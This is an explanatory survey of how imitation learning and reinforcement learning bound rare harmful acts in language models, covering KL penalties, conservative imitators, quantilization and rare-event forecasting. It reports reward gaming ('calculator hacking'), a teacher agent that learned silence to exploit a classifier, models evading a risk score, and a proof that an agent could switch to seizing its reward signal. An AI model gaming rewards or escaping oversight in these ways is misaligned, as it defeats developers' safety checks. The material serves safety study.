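Wachi, Kinoshita and colleagues (2026), in *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, use Setlur and colleagues' bound to work out when graded replies are informative. Let T be the number of tokens the base model needs to reach its first correct solution. The relative budget is

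$$\xi=\frac{H}{\mathbb{E}[T]}$$

If a model needs 2,000 tokens on average and is allowed 500, ξ is 0.25. Few replies then earn any reward, c is close to zero, and learning needs an enormous number of samples. Learning is most efficient when ξ is around 1, because some replies succeed and others fail. When ξ is large, nearly every reply succeeds, so the reward gives less information about how to improve. Imitation is weakest when ξ is near 1, because the correct solutions then range from lucky short ones to ones that barely fit the budget.

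In experiments with models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on school and competition mathematics, the reward varied most when ξ was roughly 1.5 to 1.8. Accuracy after reinforcement learning rose steeply near ξ = 1 and leveled off beyond about 1.5. Part of that rise may not reflect learning, since a model that runs out of tokens can't answer even a problem it could otherwise solve.

The theory also assumes that E[T] is finite, so the base model would solve the problem in every run if it could write for long enough. This excludes problems where the model sometimes commits to a wrong approach and never abandons it, however large its token budget.

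### Is checking easier to learn than writing?

Setlur and colleagues give the two methods different information. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, ask why reinforcement learning should help when both methods start from the same data. Their data are pairs of replies with a label for the better one. DPO, an offline method, uses these pairs to adjust the policy directly. The online method first trains a reward model on the pairs, then uses it to score new replies from the policy. Those scores contain no new human judgments, so the extra step cannot add information about human preferences and may lose some.

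Swamy and colleagues prove that the two routes reach the same optimum if optimization is perfect and the reward models can express exactly the reward functions that the policies define. A policy π defines the reward log π(reply) for each reply. If training also rewards randomness (entropy), the best policy for a reward $r$ gives each reply a probability proportional to $e^r$. For $r$ = log π, that policy is π itself, so training on the best-fitting reward model produces the best-fitting policy.

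In practice, online training did better than offline training. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models, a family of small open language models, to summarize posts, and GPT-4o judged the results. Both versions started from the same model and used DPO as the optimizer. In the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries per post, and DPO trained on the ones the reward model ranked highest and lowest. The online version's win rate was about 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and the gap stayed roughly the same when the amount of preference data changed.

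A second pass over the original pairs didn't close the gap between offline and online training. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely helped, which makes it less likely that online training does better because extra samples make the optimization easier. Swamy and colleagues suggest that a good summary is easier to recognize than to write. If so, the reward model can learn a relatively simple rule from limited data, and reinforcement learning only has to search among policies that are optimal for simple rules, while offline training searches among all policies. This advantage should disappear with unlimited data.

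In experiments, reward models much smaller than the policy picked out good summaries about as well as ones of the same size, which suggests that the rule for judging summaries is indeed simple. When the summaries were only two words long, so that writing was hardly more complex than checking, the advantage of online training shrank to about one point. It disappeared when summaries were scored by ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a human reference summary. Checking a summary by that score requires knowing the reference for its post, and anyone who knew the reference could copy it, so checking is no simpler than writing.

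The two-word test doesn't separate this hypothesis from exposure bias, because errors can hardly accumulate over two words. The ROUGE-L test is more informative, since the summaries had their normal length and online training still didn't help. But it may show only that an inaccurate reward model is useless, however hard the summaries are to write. All of these tests used the same kind of task. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against their hypothesis than against the others they considered.

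### How much does reinforcement learning add after demonstrations?

Developers usually fine-tune on demonstrations before they begin reinforcement learning, so in practice they need to know how much reinforcement learning adds. Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured this with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The model had to diagnose faults in synthetic descriptions of AI training runs, and a program graded its answers with partial credit. The table shows average scores out of 100.

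| | Hard tasks | Held-out task variants |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30.9 | 34.0 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 32.5 | 37.0 |
| Fine-tuning on 1,200 demonstrations | 82.8 | 85.5 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 83.0 | 85.8 |

In the main comparison, which covered tasks with calculations or interacting faults, reinforcement learning after fine-tuning added 0.22 points in distribution (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.51) and 0.33 points on the held-out variants (0.02 to 0.68). These intervals account for the choice of tasks but not for random variation between training runs, and each method had only one run. The held-out tasks came from the same generator as the training data, so they differ from it only modestly.

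Sagtani and Garg suggest that the fine-tuned model's remaining errors were too consistent for GRPO to learn from. On 95 of the 160 hard tasks that the model hadn't fully solved, all three of its sampled answers got the same score, which gives GRPO no training signal.

The experiment was very small, with 60 steps of reinforcement learning at a low learning rate and a total computing cost of $8.69 for the whole study. The demonstrations were perfect answers from the program that created the tasks, which favors imitation. Setlur and colleagues' theory predicts little benefit from a verifier in this case, because an expert that gives one fixed answer to each problem is easy to copy.

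*CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) found the opposite on tasks that ask for the best explanation of some evidence. Both methods drew on the same pool of training tasks, and the demonstrations were synthetic chains of reasoning. On the held-out tasks, reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers did better than fine-tuning in every case with a 4-billion-parameter model, and in 9 of 11 with a 7-billion-parameter one. This may be because imitation had to reproduce one particular chain of reasoning for each problem, while reinforcement learning could use any chain that led to the right answer. The synthetic chains may also have been worse than the perfect answers in Sagtani and Garg's study. Separating these explanations would require an experiment that varies the diversity of the demonstrations while keeping their quality the same.

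## What does a small average error say about rare harmful acts?

Studies that compare imitation with reinforcement learning mostly report average scores, in which a rare disaster counts the same as any other failed task. The error bounds do cover rare events, because total variation distance limits regret under every reward between 0 and 1, including one that penalizes only a particular harmful act. A bound on this distance therefore limits how much more likely the model is than the expert to cause any kind of harm, even kinds that nobody has defined. But a tiny difference in probability can be a huge multiple of the expert's rate, as in the earlier nerve agent example.

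### A bound for a single act

The squared Hellinger distance D², which log-loss training makes small under realizability, gives a tighter limit. Let $p$ be the expert's probability of the act and $q$ the learner's. Sorting all replies into two groups, those with the act and those without it, cannot increase the distance between the distributions, so

$$\left(\sqrt{q}-\sqrt{p}\right)^2\le D^2\quad\text{and therefore}\quad q\le\left(\sqrt{p}+D\right)^2\le 2p+2D^2$$

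If the expert never commits the act, $q$ is at most D². The table shows the highest rate that the middle expression allows when D² is 0.001.

| Expert's rate | Highest rate allowed for the learner | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 12.1% | 1.2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.4% | 4 |
| 1 in a million | 0.106% | about 1,060 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.1002% | about 1,000,000 |

This guarantee is useful for common acts. But if the expert commits an act once in a billion conversations, the guarantee still allows the learner to commit it about once in 1,000. Over 100 million conversations, that is about 100,000 cases, compared with an expected 0.1 for the expert. Using total variation alone would allow even more, about 3% of conversations, because total variation can be as large as D.

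### A dangerous learner with almost perfect log loss

The bound is nearly tight. Suppose a learner copies the expert perfectly, except that in one conversation in 1,000 it commits the harmful act instead. Every reply the expert might write keeps at least 99.9% of its probability, so the average log loss rises by at most −ln 0.999, or about 0.001 nats per conversation. If a conversation has 1,000 tokens, that is a millionth of a nat per token, compared with around 2 for a typical model's total loss. The squared Hellinger distance is also about 0.001, so this learner is almost as harmful as the bound permits.

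Log loss depends only on the probabilities the learner gives the expert's replies. It is therefore the same whether the learner puts the remaining 0.1% of its probability on spelling mistakes or on instructions for nerve agents. More demonstrations only slowly distinguish the dangerous learner from a perfect copy. If the expert never gives such instructions, it takes about 4,600 demonstrations to make a perfect copy 100 times as likely as the dangerous learner. If the learner misbehaves only once in a billion conversations, it takes about 4.6 billion.

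The harm can also be concentrated on a few prompts. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 asks for help with a weapon, and the expert always refuses while the learner always complies. If they agree on every other prompt, D² is only 0.0002.

These are worst cases, and the bound doesn't predict that a real model will behave this way. Most of a model's errors are probably wrong facts and clumsy sentences, but that is an assumption about how models generalize, and the bound provides no evidence for it.

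### Certifying one in a billion

Suppose the expert never commits the act and a developer wants a guarantee that the learner commits it at most once in a billion conversations. For the bound to guarantee this, D² must be at most 10^−9. That takes about 37 billion demonstrations under the maximum likelihood guarantee that Foster and colleagues use, with a million candidate policies and a 1% chance that the guarantee fails. For the model with a billion weights, encoded at one bit per weight, it takes about 1.4 × 10^18. If the expert itself commits the act once in a billion conversations, the bound stays above that rate no matter how much data there is.

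Testing the finished model is cheaper. If it commits the act with probability $r$, the chance of seeing no case in $N$ independent test conversations is

$$(1-r)^N\approx e^{-rN}$$

Setting this probability to 5% gives $N\approx 3/r$, so certifying a rate below one in a billion with 95% confidence takes about three billion conversations with no harmful act. Even a model with half that rate would pass this test only 22% of the time.

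The calculation also assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as real ones and that the grader catches every case. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a million would produce 3,000 false alarms that somebody has to check. Finding no harmful acts in a smaller test may be weak evidence about how the model will behave in public use. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that events developers never observed are likely to become prominent there.

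### Why a bounded loss hides catastrophe

Suppose a learner loses one point for a wrong answer and a million for helping someone make a nerve agent. If it gives that help in 0.1% of conversations, it loses an average of 1,000 points per conversation. To fit rewards into the range from 0 to 1, we have to divide all the points by a million. The learner's regret is then 0.001, which looks excellent, although the learner does as much damage as if it gave 1,000 wrong answers in every conversation.

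If there is no limit to how bad an outcome can be, the reward range R is infinite and the regret bounds guarantee nothing. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) argue that losses should be allowed to grow as events become rarer. People already take care to keep devastating events unlikely, so an event's rarity under human control may be a sign of how bad it would be. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda would worry much less about a rise in an event's probability from 1% to 2% than about a rise from one in a billion to 1%. Under a bounded loss, the two changes can add at most about the same expected loss.

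### An imitator that asks when unsure

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda design an imitator for which unlikely events stay unlikely, however bad they are. It starts with a list of possible models of the expert, each with a prior weight, and does the following at every step:

1. Update the weights according to how well each model predicted the actions the expert has chosen so far.
2. Treat a model as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all higher-ranked models.
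3. For each action, take the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it.
4. Act with these probabilities, and use whatever probability is left over to let the expert choose.

Suppose two models of a customer service agent are plausible. One assigns probability 0.7 to a refund, 0.3 to a refusal and 0 to deleting the customer's account. The other assigns 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The imitator grants a refund with probability 0.6, refuses with probability 0.3 and asks the expert with the remaining probability of 0.1. It won't delete the account on its own as long as one plausible model assigns that action zero probability.

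In a small simulation, the imitator took over from a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. A client quits if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. The imitator had about half a million candidate models and an α of 10^−14. It was run 20 times for 32,768 steps each, and about three-eighths of the steps called for a recommendation. It asked the expert an average of 487 times per run, and no client quit.

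The theory has three main parts. Let $\theta_k$ be the probability of asking at step $k$, |A| the number of possible actions, and $w$ the prior weight of the true model. First, asking becomes rarer over time, because

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k}\theta_k^3\right]\le s,\qquad s=\frac{|A|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

Without such a limit, the imitator could be safe simply by always asking. Second, the true model remains plausible forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. Third, let $x$ be the probability that a bad event happens within $t$ steps while the true model is still plausible. The proof shows that

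$$x\cdot\exp\left(-\left(\frac{t^2s}{x}\right)^{1/3}\right)\le P_{\text{expert}}(\text{bad event})$$

As the expert's probability approaches zero, so does $x$. The result holds even if the loss is unbounded and the imitator never gets to start over.

The theorem is qualitative, however. With 10 actions, a prior weight of 0.1, an α of 0.01 and 100 steps, $s$ is about 2.5 billion and the cube root of $t^2s$ is about 29,300. Even $x$ = 1 then satisfies the inequality unless the expert's probability of causing the event is below about e^(−29,300), or 10^−12,700. The theorem therefore gives no useful bound for an expert who causes the event once in a billion runs.

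For short runs, an intermediate step of the proof gives a much more useful bound than the theorem. While the true model is plausible, the imitator picks any given action with at most $1+\theta_k$ times the expert's probability, and this factor is never more than 2. Over 100 steps, the probability of a bad event is therefore at most 2^100, or about 10^30, times the expert's. If the expert's rate is one in a billion, this simpler bound exceeds 1 from the 30th step on and so no longer limits the probability. With these settings, the theorem gives a tighter bound only for runs longer than about 7.6 billion steps.

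The true model may also drop out of the plausible set, with probability up to α/w, or 10% in this example. Lowering α to 10^−10 reduces that risk to one in a billion but raises $s$ to about 2.5 × 10^33. The bound in the first result is then so loose that the imitator could ask the expert at every step for longer than anyone could run it. The travel agency simulation suggests that far fewer questions may be enough in practice, though its expert was very simple.

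The results also require realizability, meaning that the expert must be on the list. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this is infeasible in many contexts. If every plausible model makes the same mistake, their predictions match, so the imitator acts without querying the expert. Within these limits, the imitator could also serve as a reference policy that constrains reinforcement learning.

### Safety limits added after training

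A developer can also forbid harmful actions, whatever the model has learned. Geiger and Straehle (2022), in *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning*, do this for a program that imitates human drivers. A safety layer checks each action the program proposes and replaces any it can't prove safe with a similar safe one. An action counts as safe if the car can still avoid a collision afterwards, for example by emergency braking, whatever the other drivers do.

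Geiger and Straehle ask whether the layer has to be present during training. Let T be the number of steps and c the largest imitation cost of one step. Let ε be the total variation distance between the trained program's and the human driver's distributions of states and actions, averaged over time. If the program trains with the layer, its total imitation cost exceeds the driver's by at most 2εTc. If the developer adds the layer only after training, the gap can grow in proportion to εT² until it nears its maximum.

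In the example, a program trained without the layer occasionally drifts into a dangerous position but has learned to recover from it. The layer prevents the dangerous move by sending the car onto the side strip. The program never encountered the strip in training, so it stays there for the rest of the trip. The car doesn't crash, but it no longer drives like a person. The layer keeps the car safe in both cases, and the quadratic growth is in the imitation cost.

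In tests on recorded highway traffic, imitators without the layer crashed or left the road in 11% to 22% of runs. Imitators with the layer had no such accidents, whether or not they had trained with it. The average distance from the human driver's path was 0.57 to 0.60 when the imitators had trained with the layer and 0.59 to 0.60 when they had not. The difference that the theory allows was therefore barely visible, at least over the four seconds compared.

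A chatbot's equivalent of this layer is a filter that replaces a dangerous reply with a refusal. The conversation then continues from text the model might never have written, so the model may handle the next turn badly. The safety guarantee is harder to transfer because nobody can calculate everything a user could do with a reply, whereas limits on speed and acceleration make it possible to calculate everything nearby cars could do in the next few seconds.

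### Forecasting failures from near misses

A test with no harmful replies can still contain information about how close the model came to producing one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply sampled for that prompt shows the behavior in question. A model may refuse a request every time in testing and still have a one in 10,000 chance of complying. They convert each probability $p$ to a score

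$$\psi=-\log(-\log p)$$

and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, with the logarithm of the share of prompts above each score on the other axis. Extending the line gives a forecast for rarer prompts.

Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−8, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−6. The exponent shrinks in magnitude by a quarter when the number of prompts grows tenfold. If that pattern continues, the riskiest prompt in 10,000 would have an elicitation probability of about 10^−4.5, and the riskiest in a million would have about 10^−2.5, or 0.3%.

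Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mostly measured how likely each prompt was to produce one specific harmful text. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

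The deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests, and both used prompts from the same distribution. Real attackers change their prompts when the old ones fail. Even without such a change, the forecast can miss a rare kind of prompt. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 uses a trick that nearly always works. A test of 1,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of containing no such prompts, while a deployment of a million contains about 100. If the test contains none, the forecast is based only on ordinary prompts.

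Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that forecasts can also fail badly on real prompts. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

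They also prove that a small KL divergence between test prompts and deployment prompts doesn't prevent this. In a large enough deployment, the gap between the riskiest prompts of the two distributions can be arbitrarily large. The bound for a single act has the same weakness, but with replies instead of prompts.

To make the forecast accurate, they fine-tune the model to reduce the forecast's error on prompts not used to fit the line, while discouraging changes that would make the model riskier. On the toxic prompts, a version of this method designed to change the model as little as possible reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2. However, training against a risk score can make the score less trustworthy, because the model may learn to do the harmful thing in a way the score doesn't measure, such as later in its reply.

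### Estimating rare probabilities directly

Jones and colleagues used a fixed harmful text because estimating the probability of any harmful reply by repeated sampling is expensive. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, make this cheaper. They create an unsafe version of a model by shifting its internal activations, sample replies from that version, and estimate the original model's probability of harm as

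$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{\pi_{\text{original}}(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{unsafe}}(y_i\mid x)}\,h(y_i)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_i$ is one of $k$ sampled replies, and $h(y_i)$ is 1 if a grader judges it harmful and 0 otherwise. If the original model is 10,000 times less likely than the unsafe version to write a particular harmful reply, that reply counts as 0.0001 of a harmful reply. With 500 samples, the method can estimate probabilities around one in 10,000.

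Such small probabilities are common. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to only 1.6% of 313 harmful questions when it always chose its most probable token. When Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 answers to each question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the questions.

The probability of harm can also depend heavily on how a request is worded. For a question about how to spread xenophobic attitudes, the small model Phi-4 had an estimated probability of harm of about one in a million, but for the riskiest of 25 ordinary paraphrases, it was 19%. A precise estimate for one prompt can therefore be a poor guide to the risk when a user asks the same thing in different words. The method also requires access to the model's weights, and its results can be no more reliable than the grader.

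Probabilities between 10^−5 and 10^−9 are even harder to estimate. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied how to estimate the probability that a particular token becomes the model's most probable next token, using transformers with one, two and four layers. Methods that search for prompts causing this event often found none and returned an estimate of zero, the most dangerous kind of error in a safety test. An existing method that recombines parts of the model's internal activations avoided estimates of zero but tended to overestimate the probability.

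Parulekar and Liu's own method moves toward the event in stages and multiplies the probabilities of passing from one stage to the next. For example, nine stages with a probability of 0.1 each give one in a billion. This method was often more accurate than the older one when overestimates and underestimates counted equally, but the older method could do better when underestimates counted much more. A developer worried about catastrophe might therefore prefer the older method, despite its lower accuracy, because it tends to overestimate the risk.

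### Predictions from real conversations

Developers can also reduce the mismatch between test prompts and real ones. In the OpenAI study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model and had the new model write the next reply. They used the rate of misbehavior in these replies to predict the new model's rate after release. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

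The predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates observed later. When the rate of a kind of misbehavior changed by at least half, they had the direction right 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, however, they were no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute this error mainly to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which better engineering might reduce.

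Sample size is a harder limit to overcome. Even if 1.3 million conversations contained no cases, we could establish only that the rate is below about one in 430,000. Williams and colleagues set their threshold for detecting new kinds of misbehavior at about 0.003% and leave rarer risks to tests that deliberately provoke failures. A harmful act with a rate just below that threshold could still occur about 3,000 times in 100 million conversations.

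## Does keeping reinforcement learning close to an imitator make it safe?

Reinforcement learning can make an act common even if the imitator it started from almost never commits it. The usual protection is a penalty for moving away from the imitator. Training then maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\text{KL}\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}\right)$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the imitative model that training starts from and β sets the strength of the penalty. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a policy trained only to maximize a learned reward may exploit the reward model's errors. In practice, developers estimate the penalty token by token, from the logarithm of the new policy's probability divided by the base model's.

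### The price of a rare act

The KL divergence in the penalty is an average over the *new policy's* replies, and this direction makes rare acts expensive. If the base model commits an act with probability $p$ and the new policy with probability $q$, the divergence is at least

$$q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

Raising an act's probability from 50% to 51% adds 0.0002 nats to the KL divergence. Raising it from one in a billion to 1% adds 0.15 nats, about 750 times as much, although the total variation distance is 0.01 in both cases. These figures average over the trained model's replies, as developers do. Under that average, giving any probability to an act that is impossible under the base model makes the divergence infinite, so the act stays impossible. Averaging over the base model's replies instead would reduce the second figure to 0.01 nats, even if the base model never committed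 the act.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues prove in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024) that limiting total variation works badly even when the base model copies the expert perfectly. Under such a limit, the best policy raises the probability only of actions that maximize expected reward. With a limit of 0.01, it can move 1% of its probability to the highest-scoring reply, however rare and harmful that reply is.

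A limit on KL divergence is stricter, but it still allows the policy to make a rare act much more likely. The table shows how likely an act can become if the base model commits it once in a billion replies and the policy's KL divergence over the whole reply is limited to a fixed amount.

| Budget (nats) | Highest probability of the act |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.08% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% |
| 1 | 6% |
| 10 | 52% |
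| 20 | 97% |

A budget of ten nats allows the act to happen in half of all replies, even though it is only 0.01 nats per token for a reply of 1,000 tokens. Keeping the act below one in a million replies would require a budget of about 0.000006 nats.

A policy won't necessarily spend its budget this way. The exact optimum of the penalized objective is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

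If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no reply can become more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as before. With β = 0.1, this factor is about 22,000, so the probability of the one-in-a-billion act stays below one in 45,000. With β = 0.04, the factor is 72 billion. If the act's reward is 1 and the reward for everything else is 0, the act's probability then rises to 98.6%.

The cap also limits good replies. If the base model would write a correct proof once in a billion attempts, the cap keeps the proof's probability below one in 45,000. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the optimal policy under the penalty is never perfectly correct, but the shortfall can be tiny. If the base model is right 30% of the time and β is 0.1, the optimal policy is wrong about once in 10,000 replies.

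### The imitator is not the expert

The penalty keeps the policy close to the imitator, but a developer who trusts the expert wants the policy close to the expert. Imitation training makes the KL divergence from expert to imitator small, and the penalty limits the divergence from policy to imitator. Cohen and colleagues show with a two-outcome example that neither limits the divergence from policy to expert. Suppose the expert never takes a certain action, the imitator takes it 0.1% of the time, and reinforcement learning leaves that rate unchanged. The divergence is then 0.001 nats from expert to imitator and zero from policy to imitator, but infinite from policy to expert.

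Reinforcement learning can also raise the probability of the act from 0.1% to certainty. This adds ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, of KL divergence, which is within a limit of 10 nats. The dangerous learner in the earlier example had this same 0.1% rate and an almost perfect log loss. The penalty for an act is large only if the imitator assigns the act a very low probability, and a good log loss is weak evidence that it does.

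### New situations

One might hope that enough demonstrations would close the gap between imitator and expert. Cohen and colleagues prove a discouraging theorem about an idealized imitator that uses Solomonoff induction. This imitator considers every computer program that might describe the expert, gives a program of L bits a prior weight of 2^−L, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. Now suppose that something simple happens for the first time, such as the calendar reaching a particular year. The proof goes as follows:

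1. Take any program that predicts the expert. Write a second program that makes the same predictions until the event, then switches to a policy with nearly the highest possible reward.
2. The second program needs Δ extra bits to describe the event, the reward function and the reward to aim for. Its prior weight is therefore at least 2^−Δ times that of the first.
3. Until the event, both programs make identical predictions, so the data cannot change the ratio of their weights.
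4. Every program has such a partner. The imitator therefore gives each course of action at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it, and the KL divergence from that policy to the imitator is at most Δ ln 2 nats.

If Δ is 100 bits, a budget of 69 nats is enough for the agent to get nearly maximal reward for as long as it runs. More demonstrations help only by including more of the simple events, and the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The agent can also imitate the base model without using any of the budget while it waits for such an event.

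The theorem matters for safety only if nearly maximal reward is dangerous, for instance because the agent can get it by taking control of the reward signal. The theorem shows that a policy with nearly maximal reward exists within the budget, but it doesn't show that training would find that policy. Δ is small only if the reward has a short description. It does for an agent that observes its rewards and adds them up, but a policy that had to predict a reward model's scores without seeing them would need a description of the whole model.

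The largest gap between the theorem and practice is the imitator. The theorem's imitator uses Solomonoff induction, which can't be computed, and the proof relies on it giving some probability to every computable pattern of behavior. A trained network might give a sudden switch to reward-seeking much less probability than the ideal imitator does, and the theorem doesn't estimate that probability for networks.

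### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues looked for a milder version of the effect in Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model then close to the state of the art. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. A small classifier rated how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and this rating was the reward. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5.

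Each conversation was 256 tokens long, and the agent had a total budget of 10 or 20 nats relative to Mixtral. The researchers built the budget into the agent's architecture because they couldn't make a constant penalty per token work. Once the agent found a high-reward strategy, the penalty no longer mattered, and a penalty strong enough to keep mattering stopped the agent from learning anything.

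With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each silent exchange earned half a point. With 10 nats, the teacher couldn't stay silent every time, but it used almost its whole budget moving toward silence. Most of the divergence came in the first few replies, since Mixtral itself assigns a higher probability to silence after a run of empty lines. The policy in the proof likewise diverges once, when it switches, and very little afterwards. When the researchers doubled the length of the conversations and kept the budget the same, empty replies were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20.

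GPT-3.5-turbo compared the base model's transcripts with each teacher's and rated the base model's better in 84.7% of comparisons with the 10-nat teacher and 88.7% with the 20-nat teacher. So, at least in this task, a poor reward made the teacher worse even with a budget of 10 nats. There were only three training runs with 20 nats and four with 10, and the researchers discarded one of the four because that agent had learned too little.

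The experiment is weaker evidence that the imitator's errors were the cause. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. If they are right, the 10-nat policy was further from human text than from Mixtral, but they didn't measure this. They also acknowledge that silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward, so the experiment doesn't test whether reward-maximizing behavior tends to be simple.

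### A more cautious base

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues suggest replacing the base model with the conservative imitator of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda. Because it uses the lowest probability from any plausible model, it never gives an action more probability than the expert does while the true model remains plausible. Putting a smaller number in the denominator can only increase the divergence, so

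$$\text{KL}\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{expert}}\right)\le\text{KL}\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{cautious}}\right)$$

Limiting a policy's distance from the cautious imitator therefore also limits its distance from the expert. If the expert never takes a particular action, no policy within the limit takes it either.

However, these probabilities can add up to less than 1, as in the earlier refund example, where they totaled 0.9. If an agent never asks for help, each such decision adds at least −ln 0.9, or 0.105 nats, to its divergence from the imitator, so 100 of them would exceed a limit of 10 nats. The agent must therefore be able to stop and ask a person. Nobody has a practical version of this imitator for language models. Several networks together might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the networks may all miss the same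 possibility.

The remedy also corrects only the mismatch between imitator and expert. If the expert performs an act once in a billion replies, a budget of 10 nats still lets reinforcement learning raise the rate to about half of all replies.

### Limiting the ratio instead of its average

A KL budget limits log ratios only on average, so a policy can have a huge ratio for one action if it changes little else. Quantilization, a method by Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), limits every ratio separately. A quantilizer ranks the base model's possible actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top share q, in proportion to their base probabilities. No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base model. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports that a quantilizer choosing from the top 10% therefore has at most 10 times the expected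 loss of the base distribution. This holds however large the loss from a single disaster is, so it avoids the problem with bounded losses.

A quantilizer with q = 1/22,000 has a KL divergence of about 10 nats from its base. If the base takes an act with probability one in a billion, the quantilizer can raise that to at most one in 45,000, whereas a 10-nat limit on KL divergence alone would allow 52%. Best-of-N sampling similarly makes no reply more than N times as likely as it is under the base model.

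This guarantee, too, limits harm only relative to the base imitator. If the imitator commits a harmful act 0.1% of the time, a quantilizer that chooses from its top 1% of actions may commit it up to 10% of the time. MIRI also notes that quantilizers do poorly in repeated games. If an agent quantilizes 100 decisions one at a time with q = 0.1, the factor of 10 from each decision can compound to 10^100. To avoid this, the agent would have to choose among whole plans.

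### Rewards with heavy tails

The cap of $e^{1/\beta}$ requires a bounded reward, and reward models are often unbounded. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the reward as true utility plus an error, and examines how often the error is extreme. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value t falls more slowly than any exponential in t. The paper proves that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the base model, there are policies with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model.

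Suppose the base model's replies exceed a score of t with probability t^−3. A score above a million then has probability 10^−18. A policy that raises this probability to one in 100,000 gains at least 10 points of average reward, with a KL divergence from the base model of only about 0.0003 nats. If the scores followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a gain of 10 points would require a divergence of at least 50 nats. If the high scores come from errors in the reward, the first policy gains almost nothing in true utility, since it differs from the base model in only one reply in 100,000.

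The same paper contains one of the best arguments for the penalty. If the error is light-tailed and independent of true utility, and utility has no upper limit, then gradually weakening the penalty raises the optimal policy's utility without limit. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, and most of the scores looked roughly normal. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. Using the highest-scoring one in 1% of replies would have added 13 nats of divergence from the imitator and raised the average score by only about 0.02 points.

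Heavy tails therefore don't seem to be a problem for these reward models, although the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences. The assumption that errors are independent of quality is more doubtful. Earlier experiments by other researchers found that too much optimization against a reward model lowers true quality, and Kwa and colleagues think this happens because errors and quality are related.

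### Do developers still use the penalty?

Many developers of reasoning models have dropped the penalty. *MiMo* (2025), on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, reports that removing it improved learning without making training unstable. *Magistral* (2025), on the French company Mistral's reasoning models, reports that the policy moved far from the base model even with the penalty, so keeping a second model in memory wasn't worth the extra computation. By the end of that year, *Olmo 3* (2025) described leaving the penalty out as common practice and reported no over-optimization as a result. *Learning When to Think* (2026) also sets the penalty's weight, β, to zero, arguing that the penalty discourages the model from exploring behavior the base model rarely shows.

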